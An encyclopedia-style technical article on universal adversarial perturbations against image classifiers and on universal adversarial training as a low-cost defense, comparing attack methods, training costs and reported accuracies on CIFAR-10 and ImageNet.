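# Universal adversarial training: a low-cost defense against universal perturbations

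## Universal perturbations and a faster way to compute them

Universal adversarial training trains image classifiers to withstand universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one small pattern of pixel changes that makes a classifier mislabel almost any image it is added to. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced the method in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), along with a fast way to compute the patterns.

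An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image, assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is near 0 when that probability is close to 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and measure success on its 50,000 validation images, which are not used in training.

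### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually limit the alteration δ with a bound ε on its largest entry, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so that no pixel value moves by more than ε on the scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

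δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced FGSM, argues that such small changes are enough to fool a model because there are so many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes can shift the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

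Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and returns to the allowed range after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD for adversarial training, which it framed as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimize the loss after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation for each image. In practice, each training step attacks the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still lists adversarial training among the most promising defenses.

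### One pattern for almost every image

FGSM and PGD yield per-instance perturbations, so each new image needs its own gradient computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, showed that a single pattern can do the job for most images. They looked for a δ that meets two conditions, where f(x) is the label the network gives to image x and ξ is a tolerated share of failures:

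‖δ‖ ≤ ε and Prob( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ξ

The pixel-wise bound is ε = 10, about 4% of the largest pixel value in an average image, so the pattern is hard for a person to notice.

An attacker can do all the heavy computation for a universal perturbation once, in advance, and then attack a new image by simply adding the perturbation to it. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this suits an attacker who cannot run an optimization on the spot, or who wants to choose the target later, in the field.

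The pattern also works on images that weren't used to compute it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 training images and tested them on the validation set. The fooling ratio, which is the share of predictions that changed, ranged from 77.8% on the network VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still changed more than 30% of predictions on GoogLeNet. The patterns often transfer between networks. The one for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of predictions on five other networks, although the lowest ratio for any pair of networks tested was 39.2%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a single perturbation that fools various CLIP encoders and the systems built on them. CLIP is a family of models that link images with text, and developers build them into larger vision-language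 systems.

A universal perturbation must be larger than one tailored to a single image, because the same pattern has to work on thousands of unrelated photographs. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier work on ImageNet used ε = 10 for universal perturbations, while a per-instance perturbation with ε = 2 often considerably lowers an ordinary network's accuracy.

### The DeepFool-based method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns from per-instance attacks computed with *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips the label of one image. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two labels is flat, and a formula gives the shortest path to it. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary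 of every competing label, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

The universal method wraps a loop around this:

1. Start with δ = 0 and take the first training image.
2. Add δ to the image. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. If it has not, run DeepFool on the perturbed image to find the smallest extra change r that flips the label.
4. Replace δ with δ + r and project the result back inside the bound. With the pixel-wise bound, this means cutting every entry back to the range from −10 to 10.
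5. After a full pass over the images, measure the fooling ratio. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

The loop is slow mainly because it handles one image at a time. Graphics processors are efficient when they work on many images in parallel, but here each image needs the δ from the previous one. DeepFool is also slow. It usually needs fewer than three rounds, but each round computes gradients for all the competing labels. The DeepFool paper reports 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, compared with 80 for FGSM.

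The smallest change that fools the model on one image may not help build a pattern meant to work on all images. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant by Dai and Shu that picks, at each step, a change pointing in a similar direction to the previous one. It converged faster and raised the fooling ratio by 9%.

### Gradient ascent with a capped loss

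Shafahi and colleagues dropped the per-image search. They kept the network's weights w fixed and treated δ as the one thing to optimize, with the average loss over N training images as the objective:

maximize (1/N) Σ l(w, xᵢ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each step adds the current δ to every image in a minibatch and computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to δ. It then adjusts δ to increase this loss and projects it back inside the bound. A step requires only one ordinary gradient computation, so it is fast enough to repeat throughout a network's training.

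The strength of the attack depends heavily on the rule for the uphill step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the group used ε = 8 to attack an ordinary network that had 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.56%. Steps that used only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, reduced it to 13.79%, and two other common optimizers gave results within a percentage point of that. The group used sign steps on ImageNet.

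Sign steps have their own weakness, which is that they ignore the size of the gradient. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pixel whose gradient is 0.70 on one minibatch and −0.01 on the next. The signs are +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel, even though the first gradient is seventy times larger. To address this, the paper adds up the gradients of many small batches before taking the sign.

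The average loss has a flaw as a target, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and one image can dominate the sum. Take four images from a ten-category problem and two candidate perturbations, A and B, with invented losses:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Images misclassified | Average loss | Average with losses capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23.4 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
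| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The correct label has a probability of 82% at a loss of 0.2 and under 2% at a loss of 4.0, where some other label must be more likely. Perturbation B therefore fools the classifier on every image and A on only one, yet the plain average loss is higher for A.

Shafahi and colleagues replace each image's loss l with min(l, β), which reverses the ranking. The cap also stops an image from influencing δ while its loss is above β, because the capped loss is constant there and has zero gradient.

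They capped the loss at β = 9, and Liu and colleagues later reused this value for the same reason. A loss of 9 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 8,000. With 1,000 categories, at least one other label must then have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more, so an image at the cap is already misclassified, and increasing its loss further gains nothing. In tests on the network Inception-V3, repeated over five random subsets of the training data, the attack was more effective with this cap than without one.

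### Results on undefended ImageNet networks

The Maryland group ran its attack and the older DeepFool-based method on the same 5,000 training images, with ε = 10, and stopped both after ten passes. For the DeepFool-based method, the group used the inventors' code and suggested settings. The networks were trained normally, with no defense, and the attacker had full access to them.

| Network | Clean accuracy | After DeepFool-based attack | After gradient attack | Time, DeepFool-based | Time, gradient |
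|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| VGG16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |

These are validation accuracies. On the images used to compute the patterns, the gradient attack left accuracies of 17.2% and 23.1%, so it lost little or no effectiveness on new images. The speed-up is about 20 times on InceptionV1 and 6 times on VGG16. The 13× speed-up reported in the paper is the average of these two ratios, which differ by a factor of about three, so it is a rough guide at best.

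The gradient attack also cut the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 76.8% to 16.4% and that of Inception-V3 from 78% to 20.1%. *Universal Adversarial Training* reports in its abstract that the accuracy of "various network architectures" under attack is less than 20%. Of the four networks in this set of experiments, InceptionV1 and ResNet-152 fell below 20%, while VGG16 and Inception-V3 stayed slightly above it.

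### Accuracy or fooling ratio

Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy because the fooling ratio counts every changed prediction as a success for the attacker, even a change from a wrong label to the right one. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 images correctly and a perturbation changes 40 predictions: 20 from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong label to another. The fooling ratio is 40%, but accuracy drops only from 70% to 60%.

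The authors add that the fooling ratio has become uncommon, but the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues calls it the "most widely adopted metric", and attack papers still use it. Accuracy still seems the better choice for judging a defense, since users care whether the label is right. It has to be reported with the clean accuracy, because a poor classifier scores low under attack even if the perturbation does nothing.

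Together, the two measures also raise a doubt about the Maryland comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported a fooling ratio of 78.3% on VGG-16, which leaves 21.7% of predictions unchanged. Under an attack that strong, accuracy could be 36.0% only if the perturbation corrected about half of the images that the network originally got wrong, which is implausible. The older method probably fell short of its full strength because it was given half as many images as its inventors used and was stopped after ten passes. If so, the comparison is a fair measure of what each method achieves on a fixed budget, but a weaker guide to how much damage each can do at full strength.

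*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes minibatch optimization as the common approach since the Maryland paper. Its version also makes small adjustments to the network's weights and to the images at each step. At the same bound of 10, it reaches an average fooling ratio of 95.92% over five ImageNet networks, compared with 82.46% for the original DeepFool-based method. On VGG16, the ratios are 98.43% and 78.3%.

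## How the training works and what it costs

Shafahi and colleagues turned their gradient attack into a defense by running it while the network trains. Training becomes a contest over one number, the average loss on perturbed images. The weights w move to lower it, and a universal perturbation δ moves to raise it:

min over w, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σ l(w, xᵢ + δ)

With the weights fixed, the inner maximization is the same problem as in the attack, but the published training algorithms use plain cross-entropy without the cap.

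Per-instance adversarial training has a similar objective, but with the maximum inside the sum:

min over w of (1/N) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of l(w, xᵢ + δᵢ)

Each image now has its own δᵢ. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 patterns instead of one.

### Ordinary, universal and per-instance risk

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, showed how these objectives relate to each other and to ordinary training. They call a network's expected loss its risk. The ordinary risk is the loss on clean images, the universal risk is the loss under the worst single perturbation, and the per-instance risk is the loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. For any given network and bound,

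ordinary risk ≤ universal risk ≤ per-instance risk

The proof takes two lines:

- An adversary may choose δ = 0, which leaves the images unchanged, so the worst δ does at least as much damage as no perturbation.
- An adversary who picks a pattern for each image may pick the same one every time, so a free choice does at least as much damage as a single pattern.

Take two images and an adversary with only three options, with invented losses:

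| | No change | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Image 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Average | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The ordinary risk is 0.1. The universal risk is 1.35, from pattern B. The per-instance risk is 2.2, because the adversary can use A on the first image and B on the second.

Per-instance training therefore lowers an upper limit on the universal risk, and it gives some protection against universal perturbations. But it also makes the network resist many attacks that no single pattern could carry out, and Mummadi and colleagues found that this considerably reduces accuracy on clean images. The upper limit can also be too high to help. At the usual perturbation bound of 10 for universal perturbations on ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues knew of no network that could resist per-instance attacks.

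### The obstacle in 2018

In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues rejected the obvious defense, which is to copy per-instance training and compute a new universal perturbation for every minibatch. They considered it infeasible even as a baseline because a universal perturbation takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a per-instance one. Mummadi and colleagues also thought it required too much computation.

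Running even the faster attack at every training step would take far more computation than ordinary training. Ten passes over 5,000 images in minibatches of 128 take about 400 gradient computations. Repeating that at each of 80,000 training steps would take about 32 million, compared with 80,000 for ordinary training.

Pérolat and colleagues computed new perturbations only occasionally. They adapted fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves. The classifier trains for 5,000 steps. The program then computes a universal perturbation against the classifier, adds it to a growing collection, and resumes training on the clean images and on copies altered by the perturbations collected so far.

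This was still slow, taking 3,840 seconds per pass over the CIFAR-10 training images when Mummadi and colleagues timed it. They timed an earlier defense by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at 3,118 seconds. The method Mummadi and colleagues proposed, which computes one perturbation for each small group of images, took 189 seconds, the same as per-instance training with four PGD steps. They also suspected that the older defenses had worked poorly because the networks overfitted to a set of perturbations that stayed fixed while the weights changed.

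### The alternating and simultaneous versions

The infeasibility argument assumes that each perturbation starts from scratch. Universal adversarial training instead keeps one δ from the first step to the last and updates it once per minibatch. The alternating version works as follows:

1. Take a minibatch and add the current δ to every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.
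3. With the new weights and the same images, compute the gradient with respect to δ.
4. Move each entry of δ by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then cut it back to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Carry δ forward to the next minibatch.

If wₜ and δₜ are the weights and the perturbation at step t, the update of δ is

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + ε · sign(∇δ loss(wₜ₊₁, δₜ)) )

The network then trains on a new minibatch with δₜ₊₁ added to each image. The perturbation is useful for training only if it also causes errors on images that weren't used in its latest update.

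Shafahi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and minibatches of 128 images for 80,000 steps, or about 205 passes over the training set. They started the learning rate, which scales the changes to the weights, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at steps 40,000 and 60,000.

The group also tried updating δ with plain gradient steps and with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step. To compare the rules, it measured the network's accuracy just before and after each update of δ. A strong adversary produces a gap between the two measurements. If the adversary has no effect, the method is the same as ordinary training. The gap was largest with sign steps and too small to see with plain gradient steps.

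The simultaneous version updates both the weights and δ with one backward pass instead of two. This pass works back from the loss through the network's layers to compute the gradient for the weights. Extending it to the input takes almost no extra computation and also gives the gradient for each image. The average of these image gradients is the gradient for δ.

The drawback is that the gradient for δ comes from the old weights wₜ instead of the updated weights wₜ₊₁. The group argued that the order of the updates should hardly matter, since a universal perturbation depends little on the particular images.

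### Whether one perturbation can keep up

Mummadi and colleagues, who learned of the method while working on their own, doubted that a perturbation updated in small increments could keep up with the changing weights. Following one pixel by hand helps to test this. Let ε = 8, start the pixel's entry in δ at 0, and suppose that the gradient is positive twice and then negative twice:

| Step | Sign of gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
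|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 |
| 1 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | + | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | − | −8 | −8 |

The pixel can cross its whole range in two steps, so two positive steps in a row put it at 8 and two negative steps put it at −8, wherever it was before. If each sign were positive or negative with equal probability, independently at each step, the chance of ten steps without two equal signs in a row would be 1 in 512.

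The steps are therefore not small, and δ can change far faster than the weights. The doubt would be more serious with steps of size 1, which the group used for its attacks, because a pixel would then need 16 steps to cross the range.

A weakness of full-sized steps is that most entries of δ can reflect only the last few minibatches, although Shafahi and colleagues describe δ as a single perturbation that training refines across all iterations. A pattern persists only if the gradients from new minibatches keep favoring it. If a pixel's gradient is positive 90% of the time, independently at each step, the pixel spends about 89% of its time at 8. If the signs are evenly split, it spends a third of its time at each of −8, 0 and 8. The effects of older perturbations accumulate mostly in the weights.

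The large steps also make δ coarse. A pixel that starts at 0 can only take the values −8, 0 and 8, while an attacker who uses smaller steps can reach the values in between.

More recent work gives some support to reusing information from one minibatch on the next. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe *SORA*, a per-instance training method that uses little computation and sets the size of each attack step from gradients computed on the previous minibatch. They cite the Maryland group's work as a precedent and argue that the delay does little harm, because the weights change only slightly with each update and all minibatches come from the same data. Their networks resisted per-instance attacks on a range of datasets. But SORA carries forward only a smoothed estimate of how far to step, which is much less likely to go out of date than a pattern of pixel changes.

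The two versions of universal adversarial training allow a more direct comparison because, as described, they differ only in whether the gradient for δ is computed from the weights before or after the latest update. The simultaneous version, which uses the weights from before the update, was slightly less robust on CIFAR-10 and considerably less robust on ImageNet. Unless this is due to chance differences between training runs, using weights even one update old reduces robustness.

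The pixel example shows only that δ can move fast enough. It doesn't show that a few minibatches are enough to find a strong universal perturbation, or that a network that has learned to resist a series of coarse patterns will resist one optimized against its final weights. Testing this requires attacking the finished network.

### Counting backward passes

Backward passes give a rough measure of cost. PGD training with K steps needs K passes to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights. For a run of 80,000 steps, the totals are:

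| Training method | Backward passes per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 80,000 |
| Universal, simultaneous version | 1 | 80,000 |
| Universal, alternating version | 2 | 160,000 |
| Per-instance, FGSM | 2 | 160,000 |
| Per-instance, 7-step PGD | 8 | 640,000 |

The alternating version takes twice as much computation as ordinary training and a quarter as much as 7-step PGD training. Measured times roughly match these ratios. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for 7-step PGD training, which is 6.9 times as long rather than the 8 times that the ratios imply.

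### "Free" adversarial training

That 2019 paper, by the six researchers who developed the universal method and three others, applies the shared backward pass to per-instance attacks. A universal perturbation can be reused on the next minibatch because it is meant for every image, but a perturbation made for a photograph of a cat is of little use on a photograph of a truck. One backward pass also allows only one update of each image's perturbation, so the attack is weak.

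The method trains on the same minibatch m times in a row. Each repetition updates both the weights and the perturbations, so the perturbations grow stronger while the images stay the same. To keep the total number of steps constant, the method makes only 1/m as many passes over the training set. Each new minibatch starts with the perturbations from the previous one.

With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network classified 46.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8, compared with 45.8% for a network trained with 7-step PGD. More repetition reduced accuracy on clean images, from 91.5% with m = 2 to 83.9% with m = 10. On ImageNet, with a smaller bound of ε = 2, the method trained a network to 43% accuracy under PGD attack in less than 50 hours on one workstation with four GPUs.

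Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, questioned whether the carried-over perturbations helped. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for one minibatch should be a good starting point for another, and suspected that any nonzero starting point was enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with single FGSM steps from three starting points and attacked them with PGD. Accuracy under attack was 0% when the training perturbations started at zero, 42.4% when they started from the previous minibatch's perturbations and 44.0% when they started from random noise. Starting at zero led to what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on but not stronger ones.

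This objection applies less to a universal perturbation, which is meant to work on the next minibatch too. The same experiment would still be informative for universal adversarial training. If replacing δ with random noise before each update did no harm, the method's success would not depend on carrying δ forward.

Wong and colleagues also reduced the time advantage of free training. With the same general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic, free training took 21 minutes and FGSM training from a random start took 12. Both reached about 46% accuracy under PGD attack.

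### Where free training stands in 2026

Researchers still use free training as a substitute for PGD training because it takes less compute, as with the adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). But better methods are now available that need a similar amount of compute, and one of them again uses universal perturbations.

This method is FGSM-UAP, from *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024). An earlier technique stored a perturbation for every training image and used it as the starting point the next time the image came up. Pan and colleagues noticed that training programs usually crop and flip images at random, so a stored perturbation has to work on many variants of its image. This makes it a small-scale universal perturbation. They reasoned that many images could share one perturbation, which would save memory.

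In its simplest form, FGSM-UAP keeps a single universal perturbation throughout training. It adds this perturbation to each image, takes an FGSM step from there, and trains on the resulting per-instance perturbations. It also updates the universal perturbation using a running sum of past gradient signs. Earlier gradients therefore affect each update slightly more than under the Maryland rule, although a gradient's weight in the sum falls to 9% after two further steps.

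Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods, using the same network design and training data for all of them. The main robustness test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of four per-instance attacks. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-18:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
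| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.6% | 49.4% | 2,552 s |
| PGD training | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Free training matches PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack in less than a third of the time, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. The plain PGD result probably doesn't include weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but they list PGD training with averaging separately. Free training is six points behind that averaged version. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, free training reaches 13.5% under AutoAttack, against 17.0% for plain PGD training and 19.8% with averaging.

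FGSM-UAP comes within about a point of the best PGD result on both datasets and takes well under half the time. Its inventors include both people who wrote the benchmark, but they have published the code, so others can check the comparison.

The benchmark does not test universal attacks or include universal adversarial training among its methods. At the same bound, a network's accuracy under the worst per-instance perturbations sets only a minimum for its accuracy under a universal perturbation.

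## What the original experiments measured

Shafahi and colleagues tested their trained networks by computing a new universal perturbation against each one and adding it to the validation images. They used ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 on ImageNet.

### CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 networks are all wide residual networks, a standard design for image classifiers.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Points lost to the attack |
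|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 86.0 |
| Per-instance, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 40.4 |
| Per-instance, 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 1.2 |
| Universal, alternating version | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 |
| Universal, alternating version with Adam updates of δ | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.7 |
| Universal, simultaneous version | 93.5% | 86.1% | 7.4 |

Under attack, the alternating version is 5.7 points more accurate than PGD training. This lead comes entirely from its accuracy on unmodified images, which is about six points higher. The attack lowered the PGD network's accuracy by only 1.2 points, slightly less than it lowered the alternating version's. PGD training therefore defends against universal perturbations just as well, but it leaves the network worse at classifying unmodified images.

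Mummadi and colleagues likewise found per-instance adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, but costly in clean accuracy.

The alternating version lost only 1.7 points of clean accuracy, compared with eight for the PGD network. The PGD network's loss is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 CIFAR-10 networks, adversarially trained to resist per-instance attacks at ε = 8, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

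The simultaneous version matches PGD training's accuracy under attack, has higher clean accuracy and needs an eighth of the backward passes. Shafahi and colleagues describe it as only slightly less robust than the alternating version, which is fair as a description of the difference in accuracy. But its error rate under attack is 13.9%, compared with 8.2% for the alternating version, and the attack lowers its accuracy by more than four times as many percentage points.

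### ImageNet

The group trained AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, on ImageNet for 90 passes over the training images. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable labels.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack | Share of clean accuracy that survives | Top-5, clean | Top-5, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
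| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | 7% | 79.0% | 9.4% |
| Universal, alternating version | 49.5% | 42.0% | 85% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| Universal, simultaneous version | 48.4% | 28.3% | 58% | 72.4% | 48.3% |

The ordinary network is a sound baseline because its accuracy on unperturbed images almost equals the 56.5% that the PyTorch software library lists for its own AlexNet.

The defense lowers clean accuracy here by 6.9 points in the alternating version and 8.0 in the simultaneous one, more than on CIFAR-10. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of incoming images carries a perturbation made for the network in use, the ordinary AlexNet has an overall accuracy of 56.4 − 52.5p, and the alternating version has 49.5 − 7.5p. These are equal at p = 0.15, so the alternating version raises overall accuracy only if more than 15% of images carry the perturbation. The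 threshold is 25% for the simultaneous version, and about 2% for both versions on CIFAR-10. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an error that an attacker chooses may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

The alternating version gives strong protection against this attack on both datasets with twice the computation of ordinary training. The simultaneous version adds almost no computation. It gives good protection on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attack still removes about 40% of the network's clean accuracy.

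Shafahi and colleagues write in the abstract that the simultaneous version made universal adversarial training possible on ImageNet. The alternating version was also feasible, at least for AlexNet, and it gave better results on both clean and perturbed images.

### The ResNet-101 result

The group also trained a much deeper ImageNet network, ResNet-101. On images with a universal perturbation, an ordinary ResNet-101 was 7.23% accurate. The defended one had a top-1 accuracy of 74.43% and a top-5 accuracy of 92.00%. The group reported these results in one sentence, without stating outright that the defended network's figures are also for perturbed images, but the comparison makes little sense otherwise.

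The paper gives no clean accuracy for either ResNet-101. For an ordinary, undefended ResNet-101 on clean images, Lucid's *ResNet-101* page lists a top-1 accuracy of 77.4%, and MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary* lists 78.0%. The defended network's accuracy under attack is only 3 to 3.5 points below these rough baselines. For AlexNet the same gap is 14.4 points, even with the alternating version.

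These outside figures can't replace the missing measurement, because they come from other training runs with their own settings. They also don't show how much of the gap comes from the defense lowering accuracy on clean images and how much comes from the attack. If the defended network scores 77% on clean images, the defense barely lowers clean accuracy and the attack removes about 2.6 points. If it scores 74.5%, the attack has almost no effect, but the defense lowers clean accuracy by about three points. Bunzel argues that papers on defenses should always report an undefended baseline, preferably with the same network design, because readers otherwise can't tell how much accuracy is lost to the defense.

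The paper also doesn't state which version of the algorithm trained the network. If it was the simultaneous version, the result would be strong evidence that the defense can protect a large network with little loss of accuracy and little extra computation, and AlexNet's 28.3% would look like a weakness of AlexNet. If it was the alternating version, the result isn't evidence about the simultaneous one. The ResNet-101 figures therefore suggest that the defense works better on deeper networks, but they can't establish how much accuracy it loses or how much computation it adds.

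### Per-instance attacks

A longer preprint of the paper includes tests with attacks computed separately for each CIFAR-10 image. R-FGSM is a variant of FGSM that takes a random step first. The PGD attack used 20 steps of size 2.

| Training method | Universal attack | FGSM attack | R-FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 51.0% | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
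| R-FGSM | 57.0% | 97.5% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 86.1% | 56.2% | 67.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal, alternating version | 91.8% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 17.2% |

Shafahi and colleagues call the universally trained network "relatively resistant" to PGD. The network does better than the three that scored zero, but PGD still makes it misclassify about four out of five images it would otherwise get right.

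A network that resists universal perturbations may still be vulnerable to per-instance ones, because a different perturbation can fool it on each image. For example, a network might classify every clean image correctly, but ten allowed perturbations might each fool it on a different tenth of the images. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on every image would reduce its accuracy to 90%, while one who can choose a perturbation for each image would reduce it to zero.

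The network trained with Adam updates of δ comes close to this extreme. Its accuracy under universal attack is 91.6%, almost the same as the 91.8% with sign updates, but its accuracy under PGD is only 2.6%, compared with 17.2%. Any per-instance protection the method gives is a side effect that depends on the details of training, and differences in it barely show up in the universal test.

Per-instance defenses have improved greatly since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, about the same as the universally trained network, and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8. It is also much larger. Its accuracy under a universal perturbation should be at least about 75%, but Bunzel's data don't show whether it would reach 91.8%.

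The table also shows a problem with the main comparison. Shafahi and colleagues stress that universal training is more robust than FGSM training for the same amount of computation, but their FGSM-trained network had almost certainly failed in training. It correctly classified 91.4% of clean images, 95.2% of images after an FGSM attack, and none after a PGD attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same pattern in networks with catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumps while accuracy under PGD collapses.

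Wong and colleagues later fixed this failure by starting FGSM from random noise. They note that the earlier R-FGSM method used a more restricted random start and a different step size, which would explain why it also scored zero here. A working FGSM baseline would probably have done much better than 51.0% under universal attack, since PGD training, which gives similar per-instance robustness, reached 86.1%. Universal training might still have kept its lead in clean accuracy, because Wong and colleagues' FGSM networks scored about 84% to 85% on clean images.

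### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An attacker who can't see the target network can compute per-instance perturbations on another network, the source, and hope that they transfer to the target. The experiments tested this between five CIFAR-10 networks, using 20-step PGD to compute the perturbations. The table gives each target's accuracy under these attacks.

| Source network | Ordinary target | FGSM target | R-FGSM target | PGD target | Universal target |
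|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 53.9% | 71.5% | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 34.1% | – | 16.0% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| R-FGSM | 64.9% | 14.1% | – | 86.3% | 91.0% |
| PGD | 77.4% | 69.6% | 71.7% | – | 70.4% |
| Universal | 22.0% | 22.7% | 20.3% | 76.3% | – |

Against attacks built on other networks, the universally trained network held up about as well as the PGD-trained one, with accuracy of 70% to 91% compared with 76% to 86%. It did worst against attacks built on the PGD-trained network. The method therefore offers useful protection against per-instance attackers who have no access to the network and build their attacks on an ordinary one.

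Attacks made using the universally robust network were the strongest on average, leaving the other networks with an accuracy of 35.4%. The next best source, the FGSM-trained network, left them with 56.8%. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that attackers could improve their transfer attacks by making the source network universally robust.

The averages overstate this advantage because each source attacked a different set of targets. Only the FGSM source's average includes the universally trained network, which kept 90.8% accuracy. On the three targets that both sources attacked, average accuracy was 45.5% for the FGSM source and 39.5% for the universal source, a gap of 6 points rather than 21.

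The group also didn't test attacks from one ordinary network on another, so the table doesn't show whether an attacker targeting an ordinary network would do better with a universally trained source network or a second ordinary one.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) later supported part of the finding. It used ImageNet source networks with various amounts of per-instance adversarial training to build attacks that aimed to make a target network output a chosen wrong label. Against VGG16, the attacks succeeded on 40.0% of images with an ordinary source, 78.8% with a slightly robust one, and 62.4% with a more robust one.

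*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains this peak as a trade-off. Attacks transfer better if the source's gradient changes little from point to point and has a similar direction to the target's. Adversarial training makes the source's gradient steadily smoother but less similar to the target's, so a small amount works best. The universally trained network fits this account, since its resistance to PGD lies between those of the ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

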